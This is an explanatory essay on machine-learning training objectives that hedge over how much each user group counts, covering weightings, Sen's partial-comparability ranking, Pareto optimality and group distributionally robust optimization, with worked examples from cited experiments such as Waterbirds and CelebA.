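# Training objectives that hedge over how much each group counts

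## One model, many groups, and the weights between them

Machine learning systems learn by minimizing or maximizing a number called the training objective. When one model serves several groups of people, the objective is usually a sum of how well the model does for each group, weighted by how much that group counts. Often nobody knows the right weights, and sometimes people disagree about them or doubt that right ones exist. Over the past decade, researchers have worked on objectives that hedge by scoring a model against a range of possible weights rather than a single set. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, traces the underlying idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed judging a decision by its worst case, and to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1971 used similar reasoning to argue for measuring a society by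 its least well-off members.

One model often serves many groups, mostly because training a model costs far more than copying it. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, although people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is a smaller example, since the same model completes sentences in chat apps, emails and web forms. A group can be any set of people, clients or data sources whose results somebody measures separately, such as Polish speakers, owners of cheap phones or a collection of movie scripts. A group with an interest in the outcome is a stakeholder.

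Measuring groups separately matters because an average can hide large errors about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a made-up example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts the overall 50–50 split.

### Losses, rewards and weightings

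A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does for a group, so lower is better. For a spam filter, it might be the share of messages that land in the wrong folder. A reward function gives a number for how good an output or outcome is for a person or group, so higher is better. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action or output a system could produce. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible reply.

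A weighting is a list of non-negative numbers, summing to one, that says how much each group counts. If the groups' losses are L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₚ, and the weighting is λ₁, λ₂ up to λₚ, the weighted sum is

λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₚLₚ.

With only two groups a weighting comes down to one number, since whatever the first group doesn't get goes to the second.

The admissible set is the set of weightings that somebody treats as open. It might contain a single weighting, a range of weightings (the first group counts for somewhere between 10 and 30 percent), or every possible weighting. Cousins shows that when a model's score is its worst result over the set, a set with one weighting gives the ordinary weighted sum, and the set of all weightings gives the loss of the worst-off group. The second result holds because a weighted average of the groups' losses can never exceed the largest loss, and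 equals it when all the weight is on that group.

### Weights by default

Training a model to minimize average loss over pooled data weights each group by its share of the examples, even if the developer never thinks about weights. If 900 of 1,000 training examples come from group A and 100 from group B, the average loss is 0.9 times A's average loss plus 0.1 times B's. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) make this point about models trained on data from many phones or other devices, and they ask why that weighting should be the target. In one of their datasets, drawn from a census, only 413 of 32,561 people hold a doctorate, so pooled training gives doctorate holders a weight of about 1.3 percent.

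Builders of large language models set weights more deliberately, though usually to improve performance. They divide their training text into sources and decide how often to draw from each. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes sampling in proportion to volume as a common default and equal weights as the simple alternative. Temperature-based sampling sits between the two. It raises each source's share to the power 1/T, then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. Engineers tune T, and their choice can make a large difference to how much a language counts. If a language has 10 percent of the text in a two-language collection, its share rises to about 18 percent at T = 1.43, the value for the multilingual model mBERT, and to about 34 percent at T = 3.33, the value for the later models XLM-R and mT5.

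The weight that developers declare for a group may differ from the weight it gets in training. In an experiment in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a nominally equal mix of mathematics and another kind of text gave mathematics only 43.58 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that entered the loss, because training skipped some tokens when adding up the errors. The actual weights therefore depend on what is counted as well as on the stated ratio. Similarly, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting one reward function to many people's conflicting judgments as a collective choice that the method leaves unstated.

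### Four models and two kinds of text

A small experiment by Mohri and colleagues provides numbers for a worked example. They used about 300,000 English sentences of movie dialogue, averaging 8 words each, and about 50,000 English sentences, averaging 20 words each, from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of written documents. They trained the same small neural network in four ways: on documents only, on dialogue only, on both pooled together, and with a robust objective that minimizes the loss under the least favorable mix of the two. Today's language models replaced this kind of network years ago, so I use the scores only to illustrate the arithmetic, not to indicate current performance.

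The scores are perplexities, and lower is better. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next, and its log loss on a word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss over a text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as an even choice among 60 words. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, so giving every word equal probability would score 10,000.

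| Model | Documents, perplexity | Conversations, perplexity | Documents, log loss | Conversations, log loss | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-only | 83.97 | 615.75 | 4.430 | 6.423 | 414.96 |
| Conversation-only | 1138.76 | 61.01 | 7.038 | 4.111 | 108.97 |
| Pooled | 96.98 | 62.50 | 4.575 | 4.135 | 68.18 |
| Robust | 86.33 | 78.48 | 4.458 | 4.363 | 79.98 |

Models trained on one kind of text do badly on the other. The pooled model does nearly as well as the specialist on conversations but falls further behind on documents. The robust model closes most of that gap on documents but does worse on conversations than the pooled model.

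The log-loss columns are included because perplexities don't average. With a weight of 0.20 on documents, the document-only model's two perplexities average about 509, far from the 415 that Mohri and colleagues report. The overall log loss is a plain mean over words, so it equals the weighted average of the two groups' log losses, and readers can use it to work out the weight.

The pooled model's overall perplexity of 68.18 corresponds to a log loss of 4.222. If w is the weight on documents, then 4.575w + 4.135(1 − w) = 4.222, so w is about 0.20. The same calculation gives about 0.20 for the robust model, whose overall log loss is 4.382 and whose group losses are 4.458 and 4.363, and for the two specialists. All four rows agree to within a thousandth, which is good evidence that the whole column uses one fixed weighting.

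That weighting presumably reflects how much of each kind of text ended up in the test data; nobody chose it as a judgment about what matters. It doesn't match documents' share of the sentences in the collections (about 14 percent, going by the rounded sizes above), their share of the words (about 29 percent), or the 50 percent they would get as one of two groups. The weight determines which model looks better. The pooled model has a clearly better overall score, 68.18 against 79.98 for the robust model. If the weight on documents is raised to 0.80, the robust model does better, with a log loss of 4.439 against 4.487.

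### Why the right weight is hard to find

If 0.20 is an accident, then in the simplest case a correct weight exists, but nobody knows it yet because it depends on who will use the model. Mohri and colleagues point out that a phone may take part in training only when it is charging or online, so the training data can misrepresent later use. They imagine a model trained mainly on data from expensive phones, most of them used by technical people, and then released to a largely non-technical public.

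The mix of users also changes over time. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that usage has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that rank lower on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Weights matched to ChatGPT's users in early 2024 would have been out of date within 18 months.

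Better forecasts would help with that, but they wouldn't settle how much each group ought to count. Two people can agree on every fact about a model's users and still disagree on whether to count people, messages or communities. Some would instead weight groups by their stakes in a decision. The argument for doing so, as *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) puts it, is that a large group with little exposure to a decision shouldn't automatically override a smaller one that has to live with the consequences. The same work acknowledges that stakes can be uncertain or impossible to compare, that money is a poor proxy for dignity or irreversible harm, and that people may exaggerate what they stand to lose. A vote or a negotiation might still produce a weighting that everyone accepts, but their agreement wouldn't show that it was correct.

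There may be no correct weighting. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, takes this view from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A weighted score ranks every pair of outcomes, so if some conflicts between values have no correct ranking, the score must impose one with arbitrary numbers. Better data wouldn't help, because there would be no correct weighting to find.

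It is debatable how far this argument applies to groups, since Berlin was writing about values, and the documents and conversations in the table at least share a unit. The argument is stronger where groups want different things from a model than where they want the same thing in different amounts. It is also hard to test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that asking people won't reliably reveal a missing common measure, since even a survey with an explicit "incommensurable" answer relies on respondents to tell incommensurability apart from uncertainty or indifference.

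Usage logs can shrink the admissible set of weights when the future mix of users is unknown. They help much less when people disagree morally about the weights, and not at all if there is no right answer.

### Fix, hedge or decline to rank

One response is to fix a weighting anyway and defend it. This takes the least work, always selects a model, and is hard to beat if the weighting is roughly right. With the weight on documents fixed at 0.20, the pooled model is the better of the two, but you can't tell from that result whether the weight should have been 0.80.

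Another option is to hedge by choosing an admissible set of weightings and judging each model by its worst result over that set. The robust model does better by this standard, because its log loss never exceeds 4.458 over the full set, while the pooled model's reaches 4.575 when documents get all the weight. Cousins notes that this kind of guarantee holds whether the set contains one true weighting or no single true weighting exists, as when a developer releases the same model in regions with different populations.

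But the answer depends heavily on which weights are admissible. If everybody agrees that documents deserve between 10 and 30 percent of the weight, the worst case is 4.267 for the pooled model and 4.391 for the robust one, so hedging now favors the pooled model. Cousins also gives an upper limit on how much hedging can hurt, and that limit shrinks as the admissible set does. Hedging still requires a judgment about the weights, which is made when choosing the set.

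The remaining response is to rank one model above another only if it does better under every admissible weighting. If documents get between 10 and 30 percent of the weight, the pooled model always does better than the robust one, so it ranks higher. Across the full set of weightings, each model does better under some, so the method doesn't rank them. *The Axiom of Consent* recommends a similar check for stakes, which is to vary the scale within plausible limits and see whether the decision changes.

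Such a method may rarely produce a verdict when many people are involved. The overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as their number grows, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), so there may be little overlap among a service's billion users. Spizzirri adds that a developer can keep several options that no argument can rank without a weighting, but must eventually release one. Choosing it requires the developer to apply a weighting, pick arbitrarily, or hand each decision to a person.

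## Ranking only what every admissible weighting agrees on

The rule that ranks two options only when every admissible weighting agrees comes from welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether a society is better or worse off. Economists had mostly assumed either that different people's welfare can be fully compared or that it can't be compared at all. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) pointed out that people often make judgments that need some comparison but not an exact one, and set out a range of assumptions between the two extremes.

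Sen (1999) used the Emperor Nero as an example in his Nobel lecture. Most people would readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without knowing an exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fire gave Nero 1,000 units of welfare and cost each of 500,000 other Romans 2 units. The fire then did more harm than good unless a unit of Nero's welfare counts for at least 1,000 times as much as a unit of anyone else's. Anyone who rules out weights that high can conclude that the fire did more harm than good without settling the exact rate.

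*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Sen's model as a weighted sum of people's welfare, where the weights are unknown but lie within a known set. The weights convert between the units of different people's welfare. In machine learning, the losses often share a unit already, and the uncertainty is about how much each group should count. The arithmetic is the same because only the product of weight and loss enters the sum.

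### Definition and proofs

The formal version has its own chapter, *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970), in Sen's book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. In terms of group losses, option a is at least as good as option b if

λ₁L₁(a) + … + λₚLₚ(a) ≤ λ₁L₁(b) + … + λₚLₚ(b)

for every weighting λ in the admissible set. Option a ranks above b if a is at least as good as b but b isn't at least as good as a. At least one admissible weighting must therefore favor a, and none may favor b. If some weightings favor a and others favor b, the two are unranked, which differs from being equally good. When two options are equally good, a slight improvement to one for every group puts it on top. When they are unranked, a slight improvement usually leaves them unranked.

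This relation is the intersection quasi-ordering. Each weighting produces a list of ranked pairs, and the intersection keeps the pairs that appear on every list. A quasi-ordering is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Every option must be at least as good as itself, and if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a must be at least as good as c. The last property holds here because it holds for the inequalities under each weighting.

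With the full set of weightings, the rule is the same as Pareto dominance, which puts a above b if a is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Group i does better under a by dᵢ = Lᵢ(b) − Lᵢ(a). Weights are never negative, so if no dᵢ is negative, no weighted sum of them is either. The weighting that gives everything to group i has the weighted sum dᵢ, so it favors a if dᵢ is positive and b if dᵢ is negative. Excluding weights of exactly zero makes no difference, because a weighting that puts close enough to all its weight on a group that does worse under a still favors b.

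A single weighting gives each option one score. Any two scores can be compared, so the ranking is complete.

Narrowing the admissible set can add comparisons but cannot remove any, because the definition requires an inequality for every weighting in the set, and removing weightings leaves fewer inequalities to satisfy. No ranking can reverse, but a strict ranking can become a tie if the removed weightings were the only ones under which the two options differed.

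*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for software that learns a person's tastes. The method predicts a preference only if all the simplest reward functions that fit the person's earlier answers agree on it. In one example, a person has ranked four features one by one. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit that ranking, and so do values of 1, 3, 4 and 5. The first and last features together are worth more than the middle two under the first set of values (6 to 5) but less under the second (6 to 7), so the ranking doesn't settle which pair the person prefers. For a given form of reward function, further answers can add predictions but never remove them, as long as some function of that form still fits all the answers.

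A similar proviso applies to weightings. If one stakeholder accepts only document weights below 0.4 and another accepts only weights above 0.6, no weighting suits both. Requiring both to accept a weighting would leave the admissible set empty, so the definition would hold trivially for every pair and make all options equally good. When people disagree, the admissible set should therefore contain every weighting that at least one of them accepts. Consulting more people then never shrinks the set.

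### Where the four models tie

With two groups, one model's advantage over another changes linearly as weight moves between the groups, so their ranking switches at most once. In the language experiment by Mohri and colleagues, the pooled model's log loss is 0.228 lower than the robust model's on conversations and 0.116 higher on documents. If w is the weight on documents, the two models tie when 0.116w = 0.228(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.66. Repeating the calculation for the other pairs gives six ties in all.

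| Better below the tie | Better above the tie | Document weight at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-only | Pooled | 0.010 |
| Conversation-only | Robust | 0.089 |
| Conversation-only | Document-only | 0.470 |
| Pooled | Robust | 0.662 |
| Pooled | Document-only | 0.941 |
| Robust | Document-only | 0.987 |

Two models can be ranked over a range of document weights unless the weight at which they tie falls inside that range. All six pairs of models tie at some weight between 0 and 1, so no pair can be ranked over the full range. The conversation-only model is best when the document weight is below 0.010, the pooled model from 0.010 to 0.662, the robust model from 0.662 to 0.987, and the document-only model above 0.987.

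For weights from 0.1 to 0.5, the only tie is between the two specialists. The pooled model ranks first and the robust model second, but the specialists are unranked against each other. Ending the range at 0.4 excludes their tie and ranks all four models, so people can have a complete ranking without agreeing on an exact weight. For weights from 0.5 to 0.9, the only tie is between the pooled and robust models, at 0.66. These two are unranked against each other, but both rank above the specialists.

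The weighting at which two models tie depends on the ratio of one group's gain to the other's loss. Switching from the conversation-only model to the pooled one makes conversations worse by 0.024 and documents better by 2.463, about a hundred times as much, so almost any range of weights is enough to rank that pair. The Nero case is similarly lopsided. Sen concludes that fairly rough comparisons will often be enough for a decision, and Pivato gives examples such as paying for disaster relief or quarantining a few people to protect millions. The trade between the pooled and robust models is much closer, at roughly two to one. Developers choosing between well-tuned models probably face close trades more often than Sen's examples suggest.

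The weight at which the two models tie also depends on the scale. It moves from 0.66 to 0.60 if you average raw perplexities instead of log losses. For weights from 0.61 to 0.65, averaging log losses ranks the pooled model above the robust one, and averaging perplexities reverses the order. Log loss is the better choice here because, unlike perplexity, it averages correctly, but many measures of how well a system serves people have no natural scale. Pareto dominance is the same on any scale that preserves the order of each group's scores, but the extra rankings gained by narrowing the set of weights depend on the units as well as the weights.

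With more than two groups there is no single tie point, but it is still easy to check whether one option beats another under every admissible weighting. Weighted sums change linearly with the weights, so if the admissible set has flat sides, comparing the two options at its corners is enough. The corners of the full set are the weightings that give all the weight to one group, so ranking over the full set reduces to Pareto dominance. For the same reason, if one stakeholder insists on a document weight of 0.1 and another on 0.5, admitting every weight in between doesn't change the ranking. Gilbert and colleagues do an equivalent check with linear programming, a standard way of optimizing under linear constraints.

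### Who may narrow the set

A narrower set of weightings ranks more pairs of options, so a developer who wants a verdict has a reason to leave weightings out. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) work out a condition that limits this kind of exclusion. They consider people who each have a set of reward functions and reserve judgment between two options when those functions rank them differently. The standard Pareto principle tells a planner to treat one option as at least as good as another whenever everyone does, but it doesn't apply when everyone is undecided.

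Suppose every stakeholder considers all document weights from 0.5 to 0.9 admissible, and so cannot rank the pooled model against the robust one. A planner who adopts a weight of 0.5 never contradicts a ranking they all agree on, but still ranks the pooled model higher.

Kurata and Nakamura add a second principle, that if nobody considers one option at least as good as another, the planner shouldn't either. They assume that everyone's reward functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes. The principle then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one reward function from each person, the planner's set contains some weighted sum of the functions picked. The planner therefore can't discard a reward function that everybody finds plausible. If everyone has the same set, the two principles together require the planner to use that set, up to harmless changes of scale. In the example, the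 planner must keep the whole range from 0.5 to 0.9 and leave the two models unranked.

An admissible set can also cover disagreements about more than weights. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) use a set of evaluation functions with different degrees of aversion to inequality, with cases such as pandemic response in mind. One outcome ranks above another only if the functions agree.

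### A menu for a later chooser

Machine learning researchers use Pareto dominance differently. They compute many Pareto-optimal models so that developers can see what each trade-off sacrifices before choosing one. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (Súkeník and Lampert, 2022) defines a model as Pareto-optimal if no other available model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The objectives are often measures such as accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but they can also be group losses.

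Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that this also leaves the decision to the people responsible for it. One of their examples is a reservoir whose operators care about electricity, irrigation and floods. Engineers typically combine all three into one reward and adjust it until the resulting behavior seems acceptable, which means guessing at the preferences of the government or whoever else is responsible. Hayes and colleagues would rather show those people all the policies that might be best and let them choose. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes two versions of this. In one, somebody supplies the weights after training and before the system runs. In the other, users make the trade-off implicitly by picking a policy from the set.

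In either version, somebody will later fill the gap in the ranking. Sen's rule, by contrast, is a judgment about value. It ranks one option above another because no acceptable weighting favors the second, and when it leaves two options unranked, there may be nothing more to find out. Whether a developer should then decline to rank them is a separate question.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard by comparison. The document-only model is Pareto-optimal despite a perplexity of 616 on conversations, and it is the best choice only for someone who gives documents at least 98.7 percent of the weight. Pareto optimality also ignores partial agreement about the weights. If everyone agrees that the weight lies between 0.1 and 0.5, Sen's rule ranks one model first, but all four are still Pareto-optimal.

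Some models may look Pareto-optimal only by luck. Súkeník and Lampert show that, with enough data, every truly Pareto-optimal model has a close match among those that look Pareto-optimal on the training data, but a model that looks Pareto-optimal can lack a close match among the truly optimal ones. The two specialists in the language experiment may be examples, though their scores come from test data. The document-only model beats the robust one on documents by only 0.028, and the conversation-only model beats the pooled one on conversations by only 0.024. Mohri and colleagues give no error range for these scores. If either lead came from chance, that specialist could be worse than another model for both groups, and would then rank below it under every weighting.

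### An option that no weighted sum selects

All four language models are both undominated, meaning that no other model Pareto-dominates them, and best under some weighting. The two properties can come apart, as they do for three options with these losses, where w is the weight on group 1:

| Option | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Weighted sum | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 1 |
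| B | 1 | 0 | w | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

C is undominated, because A is worse for group 2 and B is worse for group 1. It also has the lowest worst-group loss. But no weighted sum of the group losses selects C. The weighted losses of A and B always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or less, while C's is always 0.6.

Sen's rule compares options two at a time, so over the full set of weightings it leaves C unranked against both A and B, even though under each weighting at least one of them beats C. If the weight is limited to between 0.45 and 0.55, C ranks below both, because neither A nor B then scores above 0.55.

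Súkeník and Lampert note that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal models in this way unless the problem is convex, which roughly means that a compromise between models has losses no higher than the straight-line average of theirs. Scoring each model by its largest weighted loss, instead of the sum, can reach every Pareto-optimal model. With equal weights, this method picks C, which scores 0.3 while the others score 0.5. The fact that weighted sums can miss models like C is one reason to use other algorithms to search for Pareto-optimal models.

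Whether C belongs on a menu depends on who will choose from it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a coverage set, which is a set of policies with at least one best policy for every possible weighting. A and B form a coverage set, so someone who will choose by a weighted sum loses nothing if C is left out. But someone who cares most about the worst-off group would want C.

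Randomizing between A and B changes this. If a system answers each request with A or B with equal probability, each group's expected loss is 0.5, which is better than C for both. Using A with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 also dominates C. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives the general result: if policies may be random, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that are best under some weighting. Even so, no weighted sum makes the even mixture the only best choice. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and with any other weights, either A or B alone has the lowest weighted loss.

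The case for mixing relies on expected losses, which may not be what people care about. If the developer flips a coin once and releases A or B to everybody, one group is certain to have a loss of 1, when C would have limited it to 0.6. Drawing again for each request brings both groups' average losses close to 0.5 over time, but people still get the worse option on about half their requests. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) deals with people who care about the whole distribution of outcomes. For them, the set of policies worth keeping contains all the Pareto-optimal ones and possibly more.

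Averaging the predicted probabilities of two next-word language models avoids the coin flip. The resulting log loss is no higher than the average of the two models' log losses, so the blended model is at least as good for both groups as choosing between the two at random, although it requires running both.

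## Group distributionally robust optimization

A developer who has to release one model needs a way to choose even when the ranking of models is incomplete. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) always selects the model with the lowest loss under the least favorable data in some set. If the set is too broad, the least favorable data may be something that would never occur, and training for it makes the model worse on likelier cases. Group DRO therefore limits the set to mixtures of groups that the developer names in advance. Most later work starts from the version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

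### The objective

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Group DRO looks for the θ that makes

max over λ of [λ₁L₁(θ) + … + λₚLₚ(θ)]

as small as possible, where λ can be any weighting in the full set.

This maximum is the worst-group loss, because the least favorable weighting puts all the weight on the worst group.

That weighting is a corner of the full set. In a smaller admissible set with flat sides, the worst case is also at a corner, because the weighted sum changes linearly with the weights. If documents must get between 10 and 30 percent of the weight, the worst case is always at one of those limits.

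### Two rounds of training

The worst group can change many times during training. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which jumped to the worst group at every step, was sometimes unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually. In each round it:

1. multiplies each group's weight by e raised to the power η times the group's loss, where η is a step size;
2. rescales the weights so that they sum to one;
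3. adjusts the model to reduce the weighted sum of losses under the new weights.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that measures every group in every round, which is easier to follow by hand. Suppose a model predicts the same number, θ, for everyone. The right number is 0 for group A and 2 for group B, and the loss is the squared error. If 90 percent of the examples come from A, average training settles on θ = 0.2. Robust training starts there, with equal group weights, η = 0.5 and a model step size of 0.1.

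| Round | θ before | A's loss | B's loss | A's new weight | B's new weight | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 3.240 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.493 | 0.243 | 2.272 | 0.068 | 0.932 | 0.767 |

In round 1, A's weight grows by a factor of e^0.02, or 1.02, and B's by e^1.62, or 5.05. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.168 for A and 0.832 for B. The slopes of the two losses at θ = 0.2 are 0.4 and −3.6, so the weighted slope is 0.168 × 0.4 − 0.832 × 3.6 = −2.93. θ moves against the slope by a tenth of that amount, to 0.493. Round 2 repeats the calculation from the new weights and θ.

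With more steps, θ overshoots to about 1.4, because B has built up so much weight, and then swings back. It eventually settles at 1, where both groups have a loss of 1 and equal weights. Under average training, the losses were 0.04 for A and 3.24 for B.

With real data, the algorithm measures the loss on one example or a small batch at a time, which adds less than 5 percent to the running time. For convex losses, like the squared errors here, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the models over T steps has a worst-group loss that exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

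Hedging over more groups also takes more data. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe training as a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks a group to test it on. For convex losses, the number of examples needed in the worst case is roughly proportional to (D²G² + K)/ε², where K is the number of groups, ε is the acceptable margin of error, D measures the range of possible models, and G measures the steepness of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues show that far fewer examples can be enough if, for every model, a few groups do clearly worse than the rest. The number of examples needed for high precision then depends mainly on how many groups do worse.

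### Waterbirds, blond men and the word "never"

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a shortcut that gives the right answer for most training examples. They made one of them, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95 percent of each kind appear on a matching background, so it can classify most training images correctly from the background alone. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land.

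CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. In the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples, the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

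Each of these groups is defined by a correct answer and a shortcut feature. A model that recognized the birds rather than the shortcut would do well on all four Waterbirds groups, so the groups don't require a trade-off. The results are therefore better evidence about avoidable errors than about conflicts between people.

Sagawa and colleagues first trained their networks until the networks classified nearly every training example correctly, even in the worst group. Robust training then made little difference on two datasets. Worst-group accuracy on new examples was 41.1 percent with or without it on CelebA, and rose only from 65.7 to 66.4 percent on MultiNLI. When every group's training loss is close to zero, so is every weighted sum of the losses, and changing the weights has almost no effect. Accuracy on the rare groups stays low because the network has memorized their few training examples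 without learning anything that carries over to new ones. This explanation fits Waterbirds less well. Sagawa and colleagues say that robust training brought no improvement there either, but their own figures show worst-group accuracy rising from 60.0 to 76.9 percent.

Robust training did much better when the network couldn't memorize the data. One way to prevent memorizing is to stop training early, here after one pass through the images or three through the sentences. The table gives the percent accuracy on new examples for the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

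| Dataset | Average training, stopped early | Average training, full length | Robust training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.7 (93.8) | 60.0 (97.3) | 86.0 (93.2) |
| CelebA | 25.0 (94.6) | 41.1 (94.8) | 88.3 (91.8) |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 (82.8) | 65.7 (82.5) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Comparing the two models whose training was stopped early overstates the benefit of robust training. After one pass through Waterbirds, the model trained on average loss had barely begun to learn the rare groups, and classified only 7.1 percent of the worst group correctly even on the training data. Full-length average training is a fairer baseline, and robust training improves on its worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

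It also lowers average accuracy by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.1 points. On Waterbirds, the average error rate rises from 2.7 to 6.8 percent. That average weights groups by their share of the training data, so waterbirds on land make up only about 1 percent of it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether that group should count for more.

Memorizing the training data hurts performance most on small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to each group's loss, equal to a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. In a version of the Waterbirds experiment that penalized large parameters to prevent memorizing, the group penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. When they made the constant too large, performance improved on the small groups but worsened on the large ones.

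### Balancing the data instead

A developer can give rare groups more weight without hedging, by giving every group the same fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by drawing training examples from each group equally often. After tuning, this method came close to robust training on Waterbirds (88.0 percent against 91.4) and CelebA (83.3 against 88.9). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 percent, against 77.7 for robust training and 66.4 for average training.

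*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) made a more thorough comparison, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running each combination five times. One of the methods discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. The paper also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the model must spot toxic online comments and the groups depend partly on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

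| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Discarding to equal sizes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, the differences between group DRO and balancing are small enough to be due to chance, and discarding data made each pass through the data about seven times faster. Average training did far better here than in the earlier experiments, presumably because Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for settings that helped the worst group. As a result, group DRO beat average training by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds.

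Discarding images until every group is the same size leaves 224 Waterbirds images, under 5 percent of the total. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a partial explanation by proving that balancing can lower worst-group error for a simple linear classifier when the data contain enough extreme values. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks may be too easy. The networks had already been trained on large collections of other images or text, so a few hundred pictures may be enough to teach them to ignore the background.

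MultiNLI is different because the shortcut applies to only a small part of the data. Most sentences contain no negation, so the model has to learn the real task anyway. Balancing discards about 96 percent of the examples to fix a mild problem, while group DRO can shift the weights only as far as the losses require. Idrissi and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and conclude that group DRO may be worth its extra complexity in such cases.

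Equal weights are also an arbitrary choice, since some groups may be harder to serve than others. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, agree that group DRO takes a lot of compute and is unstable for neural networks, but they look for a better fixed mixture than an equal one. Under certain conditions, a model that fits the right mixture perfectly also solves the group DRO problem. On tabular census and face-attribute data, their mixtures improved accuracy over balancing by a relative 2.3 to 5.9 percent when the groups differed moderately in how common each answer was.

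### When nobody has labeled the groups

Both group DRO and balancing by group require a group label for every training example. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why labels may be missing: people may prefer not to reveal their race or gender, labeling is expensive, and some groups, such as subtypes of a disease, may not have been recognized yet. Software could guess the missing labels, but it could mislabel people or reveal information they chose to withhold.

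Group labels matter most for choosing between finished models. Idrissi and colleagues found that picking settings by average accuracy on the validation data, a separate set used for this purpose, cut group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy from 80.5 to 65.6 percent. A method that balanced the data only by correct answer, and used group labels for validation but not for training, still reached 76.2 percent. A developer with a limited budget should therefore label the validation data first.

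Lokhande and colleagues instead hedge over who belongs to which group. Their method considers every way of assigning the unlabeled examples to groups that roughly matches the known group sizes, and trains against the assignment with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss. When the group sizes must be estimated from the labeled examples, the guarantee assumes that group labels are missing at random. That assumption may well fail if people in some groups have more reason than others to keep their membership private.

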